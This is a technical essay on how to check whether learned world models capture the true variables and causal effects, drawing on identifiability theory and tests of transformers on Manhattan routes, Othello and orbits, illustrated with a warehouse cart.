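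Trained networks do confuse such explanations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human, with a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings by braking only when the light is on, which fails on the road. They produced the same fault deliberately by adding the previous move to the input of networks that copy expert play. In Pong, these networks predicted held-out expert moves better than networks without the previous move, but scored fewer points. In a driving-simulator study that they cite, a network given the car's past path also fitted held-out recordings better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 for a network without it.

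Someone could expose the mistake by switching the dashboard light on or off and checking whether the expert's braking changes. But in the procedure de Haan and colleagues propose, the untested policies first drive to find situations worth asking the expert about. Engineers who cannot allow that would have to stage the situations themselves.

### When driving records are enough

Suppose the records contain 1,000 approaches to a packing station. The drivers braked hard on 300 of them and stopped before the line in 285 of those. The records don't show whether hard braking would have worked on the other 700, so they are consistent with a model in which it always succeeds there and with one in which it always fails. If the policy braked hard on every approach, it could therefore stop before the line anywhere from 28.5 to 98.5 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations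 for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves more generally that, for any sequence of actions from which the drivers sometimes departed, there is an alternative world with the same records but a different distribution of outcomes under that sequence.

One plausible rival explanation is that the drivers notice fine dust that the cart's sensors miss, and brake hard only where the floor is clean. The recorded hard stops would then be shorter than the policy's, because the policy would brake hard on dust too.

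Engineers can work out the effect of a command from the records if two assumptions hold. The first is that, apart from pure chance, the drivers chose their commands based only on what is in the records. The second is that they used every command in every kind of situation. Engineers can then compare approaches with the same recorded position, speed and load, and treat the choice between hard and gentle braking as random. They can find missing commands by counting, but they can't tell from the records whether anything unrecorded influenced the drivers' choices. They can rule that out by having the drivers follow a random list of commands.

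### A rotation that no observation can reveal

Records can also leave open what the separate variables are. Suppose the cart's position along an aisle and its load vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure both from their averages in units of their standard deviations, say 10 metres for position and 150 kg for load, and call the results p and l. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new coordinates:

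u = (p + l) / √2 and v = (l − p) / √2

A scatter plot of p against l is a round cloud, and rotating it doesn't change its shape, so u and v are also independent with the same bell curves. A network that stores u and v can compute p and l from them, so it can predict the same camera and scanner readings as a network that stores p and l. We therefore cannot tell from the readings alone whether a network's two coordinates are position and load or two mixtures of them.

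An action can reveal the mixture. Suppose a worker puts 150 kg on a parked cart, and everyone accepts that this changes only the load. Then l rises by one unit and p stays the same, but u and v both rise by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The network's later layers may work well with u and v, so the mixture need not make the cart drive badly, but it misleads an inspector who takes u for the load. If the inspector raised u by two units to add 300 kg, the represented load would rise by only 212 kg and the represented position would move by 14 metres.

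Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is general. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. This holds even for uniform variables, whose square scatter plot would change if it were simply rotated. One can stretch the square into a round cloud, rotate the cloud and squash it back into a square. A method that uses only the observations therefore cannot tell the original variables from the scrambled ones without assumptions about both the model and the data.

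Real data might have enough structure for well-chosen assumptions to work. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on images with known factors. They combined six methods, six strengths of each method's main setting, 50 random starting points and seven data sets, and scored how cleanly each network separated the factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores, method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

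Settings chosen on labelled data were less reliable when reused on a different data set with a different score. They did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9 per cent of trials, compared with 80.7 per cent when the data set and score stayed the same. No quantity that a developer can compute without labels, such as image reconstruction error, reliably identified the good networks. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), adds that different scores can give different results about which networks separate the factors well.

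These were small image networks, so the percentages are a poor guide to current world models, but the theorem still holds. For the cart, an engineer can easily get around it by labeling a few dozen states with a platform scale and a tape measure, then finding which directions in the latent state encode load and position. Those labels are enough if the network has only rotated the variables, but if it has scrambled them in a more complicated way, the labels have to cover the whole range of positions and loads.

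### What deliberate changes add

Deliberate changes can separate the variables even without labels, as Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues show in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022). Their main result assumes that a polynomial turns the hidden variables into sensor readings and that different states always give different readings. It also assumes that the variables' values fill out a region, so that no variable is just a function of the others. The learner trains an encoder, which turns readings into a latent state ẑ, and a decoder, which reconstructs the readings from ẑ and is a polynomial of the same degree. Perfect reconstruction then forces the latent state to be a linear mixture of the true variables z plus a constant:

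ẑ = Az + c

The case of one variable and degree two shows why. The readings depend on z and z², and the decoder has to reproduce them from ẑ and ẑ². Both ẑ and ẑ² must therefore be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a straight-line function of z.

This rules out curved distortions but not rotations. Ruling out rotations requires data in which one variable stays fixed while the others vary. An engineer might bolt 200 kg of steel plates to the cart and drive it all over the warehouse. The learner then looks for a combination of latent coordinates that stays constant on those drives. Any combination that included position or heading would change as the cart moved, so the constant one depends on load alone. The learner doesn't need the weight of the plates, or even the information that load was the fixed variable. Doing the same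 for each variable recovers all of them, up to their order, scale and zero point. The data can also come from existing records, such as every trip that a cart made with the same crate.

Interventions still help when they give less control. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, while an *imperfect* one only changes their influence. Suppose heavy loads are common in aisle 7 and never occur in aisle 3. Assigning crates to aisles at random is a perfect intervention on load. Moving a few crates of every weight into every aisle is imperfect, because loads in aisle 7 are still heavier on average. Either way, every load from 0 to 600 kg occurs in every aisle.

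Ahuja and colleagues prove that this is enough for partial separation. If the range of one variable no longer depends on certain others, some learned coordinates mix only one group of true variables, and other coordinates leave that group out. If the range is independent of every other variable, one variable separates completely, up to scale and zero point.

In their tests with artificial polynomial sensors, one fixed-value data set per variable raised the match between learned and true variables from 60–80 out of 100 to 95–100. For computer-drawn images of two balls, which do not follow a polynomial, the match was only 33–43 with one data set per variable and 81–88 with nine. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) show in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* that for any smooth, reversible relation between variables and readings, polynomial or not,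 ordinary records plus two sufficiently different perfect interventions on each variable are enough to recover the variables. The learner doesn't need to know which two data sets changed the same variable.

Conditions sometimes vary between data sets without anyone intending it, as they might between seasons or sites. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) study what a learner can recover from such variation. What it can recover depends on which variables are directly related. Suppose the cart's position influences its load, because the stock has fixed places, and its heading, because the aisles are one-way. With these three variables and two links, their theorem requires nine sufficiently different sets of conditions. Even then, it guarantees a clean recovery only for position. The learned load variable may still partly encode position,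 which is the same error that made the cart infer weight from the aisle.

A real learner may fail to recover the variables even when a theorem proves that recovery is possible. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They set the three colour levels and two filter angles, so they knew the right answers. A method that relies on interventions scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated images of the tunnel and 0.285 on real ones. It assumes that the same inputs always give exactly the same image, but the real light flickers and the sensors add noise. The other two methods also failed to recover all the inputs, on both simulated and real data. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five from the real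 images. An engineer who can weigh the cart should therefore do so, even where a theorem implies that unlabelled data would be enough.

### The same arm under two ways of moving

How the data were collected can matter as much as what the sensors record. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two frames of a video. To stop the network from giving every frame the same representation, it also pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that ideal training recovers the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection, if those variables are independent and Gaussian and each drifts in a steady, linear way.

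The proof compares how strongly different features correlate between consecutive frames. If each variable has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Pulling the representations of consecutive frames together favours the features with the highest correlation, and therefore favours the undistorted variables over any curved distortion of them. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

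They tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a broad Gaussian, the learned representation matched the true angles with a score of up to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. When they instead used frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the same arm towards targets, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. With adjacent frames as pairs, a linear readout recovered one joint angle with a score of 0.71 and did not recover the other at all. With frames eight steps apart, it recovered both with scores of about 0.8, but the angles still accounted for only half of the variation in the representation.

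The policy's recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions: the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. The experiment doesn't show which of these caused the failure, but it does show that a physical system can be identifiable from one set of recordings and not from another. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. Warehouse drivers don't explore this way. They follow a few routes and mostly drive either empty or full, so the load has two peaks, one near zero and one near 600 kg, and is far from Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues call it "unknowable from observations alone" whether real hidden variables are Gaussian, but the load can be checked by weighing it on a platform scale.

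### Separating the action from the habit

LeJEPA's theorem covers the state and not the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to a world whose state z changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise

Here aₜ is the action, A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes what the action adds. The state and the actions are Gaussian, and the learner observes an invertible, possibly highly nonlinear function of the state. It learns by predicting its own next latent state from the current one and the action. If the data meet a spectral condition and an action condition, the best possible learner recovers the state, A and B, all up to one common rotation or reflection.

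For each direction in the state, λ is the share of the next step's variation that the current state and action predict. The *spectral condition* requires the smallest λ to be larger than the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.9, every λ must be above 0.81. Otherwise the network might store a curved feature of the most predictable variable, such as its square, in place of the least predictable variable, because the curved feature might be easier to predict. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the experiments, the errors changed smoothly as the data crossed the threshold.

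The *action condition* requires the recorded actions to vary in every direction even when the state is fixed. Suppose the cart's next speed is its current speed plus half the command, and the drivers always give a command of −0.4 times the current speed. The next speed is then always 0.8 times the current speed. A model in which commands do nothing and the cart loses 20 per cent of its speed by itself fits these records perfectly. So does every other model of the form next speed = A × current speed + B × command in which A − 0.4B = 0.8.

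A little variation makes B identifiable in principle but leaves room for large errors. Suppose a model gets the effect of each unit of command wrong by D, and the drivers' commands scatter around their habits with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error on the records is then D²σ². If a planner tries commands with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error becomes D², which is 1/σ² times larger. With σ = 0.1, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the typical error tenfold. A cart model with a typical error of 10 mm on the records could therefore have a typical error of 100 mm on the planner's commands, which is the claim's entire tolerance. A particular model may do better.

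Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. When the data contained only habitual actions, their models predicted the effects of those actions accurately but the effects of other actions badly. As the recorded actions became more varied, the error of a planner that used the models shrank almost to zero.

The cart does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. No single reading gives the load, and stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the dynamics are not linear. But the action condition doesn't depend on those details. If the commands never vary in some state, no method can learn their separate effects in that state without further assumptions.

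One such assumption is a known neutral action. *IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination. In the records, braking coincides with being far along the road, so a model could learn that braking moves the car forward. The paper's method uses a "zero action" that makes no immediate change to the state. Records of the zero action show how the car moves by itself, and the learner can attribute any difference from that motion to the other actions. This works only if the records contain the zero action in the relevant states and the engineers have chosen the zero action correctly. On the warehouse cart, a speed command of zero means braking, so the neutral action would be to release both motor and brakes.

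### Someone has to act

Data can usually settle how the world responds to actions only if someone, not necessarily the model under test, has acted in varied ways that cover everything in the claim. Test staff could put crates of every weight in every aisle, brake with random force at random points, including the ends of aisles, and give turn commands at several speeds. The calculation for controlled world models gives a rough idea of how much variation is enough. The typical error can double if the test commands vary half as widely as the planner's, and grow tenfold if they vary a tenth as widely.

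Trusted physics can replace some of this driving. If the brakes supply the same force whatever the load, full-force stops with an empty cart and a full one determine the stopping distances for loads in between, and a few stops with 300 kg on board can test that assumption. But one row of the claim requires the policy to use the load represented in its latent state, and checking this requires looking inside the network because no data about the warehouse can settle it.

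The cart's engineers can go through the following assumptions before they plan any test:

| Assumption | Can data test it? | What the engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The records contain every permitted command in every kind of situation | Yes | Count the records for each combination of command, speed, load and place |
| Nothing outside the records influenced both the choice of command and the outcome | Not from the same records | Choose commands at random, which makes the assumption true |
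| Adding weight changed the load alone | In part | Fix beforehand what counts as adding weight, and measure the other variables before and after |
| Different states give different readings | In part | Look for identical readings at different weighed loads, since one such pair refutes the assumption |
| The hidden variables are independent and Gaussian | Not from unlabelled readings | Measure a sample of positions and loads and plot them |
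| Every direction of the state is predictable enough for the spectral condition | Not from unlabelled readings | Estimate the predictable shares from measured positions, headings and loads |
| Sensor noise has the form that the theorem assumes | Yes | Take repeated readings with the cart in the same known state |
| Training found the best solution | In part | Train again from several random starting points, since disagreement reveals a failure but agreement does not rule one out |
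| The list of variables is complete | In part | Look for stops that the listed variables fail to predict |

The last assumption is the hardest to secure through test design, because random commands and loads don't reveal the effect of a variable that stays the same throughout the tests. Suppose the brakes lose force when hot, but every test drive starts with cold brakes and lasts ten minutes. A model without brake temperature would fit the data, and its error might not appear until the first long stops, hours into a working shift. Someone who knows about brakes has to add temperature to the list of variables.

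## Testing the model on problems whose rules are known

People wrote the rules of a board game, a street map or a simulated planet, so they can list every variable that affects it, which nobody can do for a real warehouse cart. An examiner can use the rules to work out the right answer to any question and compare it with the model's answer. A fault in the model cannot distort the right answer, and the model does not act on anything because the whole check runs on a computer.

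### Different routes to the same place

In a smaller version of the warehouse, a single aisle has five bays, numbered 1 to 5. A cart starts in bay 1, and at each step it moves left, stays put or moves right, without leaving the aisle. A network trains on sequences of legal commands by predicting the next one. Checking that each predicted command is legal would not reveal whether the network mixes up bays 2, 3 and 4, because all three bays allow the same three commands. Longer sequences can separate them, since a cart can move left twice from bay 3 but only once from bay 2.

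Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this into a general test for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that in the simplest description of such a world, for any two states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. That sequence can be long. In a version of Connect-4 where two players drop discs until all seven columns are full, and each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, picks a legal column in more than 99 per cent of states.

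Their *compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "right, right" and "right, right, right, left", which both end in bay 3. The network should allow the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test uses two histories that lead to different states. The examiner lists the shortest continuations that the rules allow after the first history but not after the second, then makes the same kind of list from the network's predictions. *Recall* is the share of the true list that the network also allows after the first history but not after the second, and *precision* is the share of the network's list that is correct. A network gives almost every continuation at least a small probability, so the examiner needs a threshold. In the main results, a continuation counts as allowed if every step in it has a probability above 1 per cent.

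### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, on directions through Manhattan and then applied the tests to them. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and one from random walks.

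By the usual measures all three did very well. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and the first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A simple readout of internal activity gave the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid routes with random detours at 1%, 10% and 50% of turns |
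|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69%, 8%, 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52%, 3%, 0% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99%, 100%, 97% |

In a detour, the examiner replaces the network's next turn with a random legal one that still leaves a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route training sequences average about 38 turns, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn affects just under a third of such routes. The first network's success rate fell by 30 points, from 99 to 69 per cent, so a single detour usually seems to have ruined a route.

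Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The random-route network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets in the network's map.

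The compression score needs careful reading because it is very strict. For each pair of histories, the examiner samples 30 complete continuations after one history, and the pair fails if any step in them falls below the probability threshold after the other. If each continuation had 40 steps, a mismatch in about one step in 1,700 would make half the pairs fail. The score also depends on the threshold. The random-route network's compression score drops to 0.16 at a threshold of 10 per cent and rises to 0.99 at one in a million. At the lower threshold, however, recall drops to 0.11 because the network allows many continuations that it ought to rule out. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids the threshold by testing models with adversarial sequences.

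The detours help show which failures matter. The random-route network failed half the compression pairs but still completed 97 per cent of its routes when half the turns were detours. An engineer who needed a cart to re-route around blocked aisles could reasonably accept that network and reject the other two, although all three produce legal turns almost every time.

### What a network learns from a few examples

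A fixed set of predictions shows only how a network does the job it trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how it generalises when it learns something new. Any learner that sees a few examples has to guess about the rest, and its *inductive bias* is the kind of guess it tends to make. If a network's internal representation of the aisle is organised around the cart's bay, then a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the bay should be enough for it to extend that quantity correctly to new routes. Their *inductive bias probe* checks this in five steps:

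1. The examiner states which world model to test for, by assigning every input to a state. Here the inputs are command sequences and the states are the five bays.
2. The examiner invents a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collects 100 sequences with their labels. Sequences that end in the same state always get the same label.
3. A fresh copy of the network trains briefly on those 100 examples, which is called *fine-tuning*.
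4. The fine-tuned copy predicts labels for sequences outside the 100.
5. The examiner repeats this for 100 invented tasks and compares the predictions for pairs of sequences across all of them.

Despite its name, the probe never reads the network's internal activity. It produces two scores, one for respecting states (R-IB) and one for separating them (D-IB):

R-IB = probability of equal predictions, given the same state

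D-IB = 1 − probability of equal predictions, given different states

### Five bays by hand

Four routes and four invented tasks are enough to see how the scores behave. Suppose the random labels for bay 3 are 1, 0, 1, 0 across the four tasks, and those for bay 4 are 1, 1, 0, 0. Suppose also that one network ignores the bay and bases its predictions on the last command alone:

| Route from bay 1 | Final bay | Correct labels in tasks 1–4 | Predictions from the last command |
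|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| right, right, right, left | 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| right, right, right | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| right, right, stay, right | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Two pairs of routes end in the same bay. The network's predictions agree in two of the four tasks for the first two routes and in all four tasks for the last two. They therefore agree in six of eight comparisons, so the raw R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs end in different bays, and their predictions differ in 4 of 16 comparisons, so the raw D-IB is 0.25.

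A perfect network would not get a raw D-IB of 1. Different bays have independent random labels, which match half the time, so the best it can expect is 0.5. A network that guesses at random gets a raw R-IB of 0.5, not 0. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (A sentence in their appendix gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since it also treats large values as better.) A rescaling that fits this description doubles the raw D-IB, and doubles the raw R-IB and subtracts 1:

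| What the network's predictions follow | Agreements, same bay | Scaled R-IB | Agreements, different bays | Scaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bay | 8 of 8 | 1 | 8 of 16 | 1 |
| The last command | 6 of 8 | 0.5 | 12 of 16 | 0.5 |
| Whether the cart is at an end of the aisle | 8 of 8 | 1 | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| Nothing (random guesses) | about 4 of 8 | about 0 | about 8 of 16 | about 1 |

Either score alone can therefore easily be misleading, because a network that treats the middle bays as the same state gets a perfect score for respecting states, and random guessing gets a perfect score for separating them.

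### Aisles and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on exactly this kind of aisle, with two to five positions, and on the board game Othello. They compared transformers, which can look back over the whole sequence, with four designs that carry a running summary forward: RNNs and LSTMs, which are older, and Mamba and Mamba-2, which are newer. Every network predicted legal moves in the five-position aisle 100 per cent of the time, and in Othello at least 99 per cent of the time. As a baseline, they fine-tuned untrained copies of each network on the same invented tasks. Each cell below gives the untrained score and then the trained one:

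| Network | Aisle, R-IB | Aisle, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

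In the aisle, training raised every network's score for respect for state, but the transformer ended up lowest on both that score and separation. The networks did better when the aisle had fewer positions. In Othello, training lowered every network's separation score and did not raise the transformer's score for respect for state. By these scores, a transformer trained on millions of games generalised from the board no better than an untrained one.

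Training did help on at least one task. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict three real properties of the board, such as which colour has more tiles. On the tile-majority task, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent, the reverse of their ranking by probe score. The researchers report that a combined score, R-IB divided by 1 − D-IB, correlates with accuracy on the three properties at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and they conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But they omit the signs of these correlations, and all three are negative when calculated from the scores in the paper. Networks with higher combined scores were less accurate, largely because of the untrained RNN, whose near-random predictions gave it a separation score of 0.99.

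The scores also depend on settings such as the number of examples per task. When that number rose from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's respect for state in Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its separation rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Engineers who use the probe should fix the settings beforehand, compare each network with its own untrained copy, and confirm any verdict on a task they care about.

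### Planets and five false laws

The paper's best-known result concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions as sequences totalling 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999).

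Each task invented for the probe was a simple function of a planet's true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The researchers compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. When the oracle's predictions for two orbits were similar, the transformer's should have been similar too, but often they weren't.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fit the transformer's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different false law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another on sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program found the true law all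 five times when given the oracle's predictions.

The transformer's force predictions followed no sensible law even after Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem of unknown masses. That problem could have explained the poor predictions, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, and no network could work it out from positions alone. To reduce it, they included two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses.

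The five formulas show that the fine-tuned transformer predicts forces badly and inconsistently, but not that it stores five strange laws of gravity. A search program returns some formula for any set of numbers, including poor predictions with no simple pattern.

### Newton's force from two positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in the network's design, the first being how it receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. Before training, the lists for neighbouring bins are therefore no more related than those for distant bins. It is as if engineers divided a 70-metre aisle into one-centimetre slots, named the slots at random, and made the cart's model learn which ones are adjacent.

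Liu and colleagues examined the released transformer and found that it had only partly learned a map of how the bins are arranged in space. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the numbers representing its bin had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such an inaccurate map cannot easily compute distances, let alone forces that depend on their squares. In a simplified one-dimensional setting, they found that the map improved with more data and worsened with more bins. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map as accurate.

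Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up over a rollout. Vafa and colleagues had found that plain coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from an imperfect history. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

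These two changes still did not produce Newton's law. The third change was to the *context window*, the stretch of history that the network can see. With 100 past positions, its internal activity held the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two past positions, this reversed, and a readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. A standard approximation shows why a short window has this effect:

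rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The network receives the two positions and has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve.

The reply answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so nobody knows whether the network with the short window would apply Newton's law to new tasks. Their problem was also easier because the central mass is the same in every orbit, so the force per unit mass depends only on position. The original problem involved two varying masses. A readout may also recover a signal that has little effect on the network's output. Still, Liu and colleagues show that the original result applies less to transformers in general than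 to one transformer with a particular encoding and a long window.

### Changing the design before release

The dispute is encouraging for anyone checking a model before it acts. One group found a fault without deploying anything, another traced it to specific design choices, and retraining changed what the network represented. Engineers could take the same approach with a cart that fails a test in the workshop.

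But the most effective change relied on already knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because Newton's law determines the next position from the last two. The same window would not work for the cart, because two readings cover only a tenth of a second and contain almost no information about the load while the cart rolls at a steady speed. The network has to retain an estimate of the load from the last time the cart sped up or braked, which may have been minutes ago.

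An engineer choosing by prediction error would not have picked the Newtonian network either. The networks with longer windows predicted future positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Knowing the force is useful when something new happens. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, but the gravitational force at its current position is still correct. Liu and colleagues speculate about this kind of advantage but did not test it. For the cart, the equivalent would be a command that no driver gave, so engineers who pick a design by its error on driving records could well pick the wrong one.

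Other changes to training need less knowledge of the answer. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer together with a small second network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that, if this training succeeds perfectly, each internal state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The theorem does not guarantee good compression, because a state that stored the whole history would also satisfy it. In their tests, however, the method compressed histories better than ordinary next-token training.

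*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) again tests networks on the shortest routes through Manhattan. Its networks predict several turns ahead and align those predictions with the internal states that the true route produces. Predicting eight turns ahead raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and success with 1 per cent detours from 69 to 73 per cent, but lowered the precision of distinctions from 0.357 to 0.285. Making the representations of states that share a future more similar can also make it harder to distinguish states that should be separate. On smaller maps, predicting further ahead made the networks slightly more likely to propose turns onto streets that do not exist.

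The choice of training routes made more difference than looking further ahead. The comparison in the Manhattan study is imperfect because the random-route network was larger than the shortest-route one and trained on about 40 times as many tokens. But the network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-route network and trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route one, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route one. The variety of routes therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training data, at least here. This is further evidence for varying the cart's test drives.

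### Models that choose actions

Route and orbit predictors do not control anything. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of model that do, called DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the world move and then encoding what the sensors observe:

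f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

Here z is the latent state, a is the action and f̂ is the learned prediction. The second condition is that different states of the world never share a latent state.

To test the first condition, the researchers gave each model a recorded sequence of random actions and had it predict its own latent states many steps ahead. They computed the R² between these predictions and the latent states the model inferred from the actual observations. Models that learned from camera images often earned high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were essentially uncorrelated across tasks (−0.11).

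A model can score well despite bad predictions because the parts that choose actions and estimate rewards can compensate for them. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts from TD-MPC2 and planned with its predictions alone, the camera-based versions did much worse on the pendulum and the pole, while versions with accurate rollouts did as well as before. Many of the camera-based models' errors were in velocity, which a single image does not show.

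Their rollout score compares the model's predictions with its own inferences, so it can miss an error common to both. If the cart's load entry sticks at 300 kg, the predicted and inferred loads match at every step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also check how well a readout can recover the true state from the latent state, using the simulator's values as the correct answers. This check would expose the stuck load, but it can miss prediction errors. When they added noise to otherwise exact predictions, the readout stayed perfect while the reward fell.

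### Choosing the reference world

All these tests need a world whose rules the examiner can write down, and the 2024 tests also need it to have finitely many states. Engineers can write such rules for parts of a warehouse, though not for all of it. They have a floor plan and a formula for stopping distance, and they can state which histories ought to be equivalent. For example, if one cart picks up a 500 kg crate in aisle 3 and another picks one up in aisle 7, they are in the same state once they reach the same spot at the same speed and heading, so their stopping forecasts should match. A network that infers weight from the aisle would fail this compression test in the workshop, before anyone rearranges the stock. The test would not catch a network that ignores brake temperature, because the engineers' rules ignore it too.

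A network can also fail a test because the examiner chose the wrong reference. Suppose the examiner defines the state as the cart's bay alone, but the network also tracks battery charge. The network would then make different predictions for two routes that end in the same bay with different charge, and the test would count this as an error even though the distinction is real and useful.

A network's failure to match one world model also does not show what the network uses instead. For the aisle and Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks instead group together states with the same legal next moves. The trained transformer's separation score was 0.46 for Othello boards that share their legal moves and 0.63 for boards that do not, and all five designs showed the same pattern in both worlds. Grouping by legal moves therefore explains part of the networks' behavior, but not all of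 it, because a network that used only legal moves would have scored zero on boards that share them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test candidates that somebody proposes.

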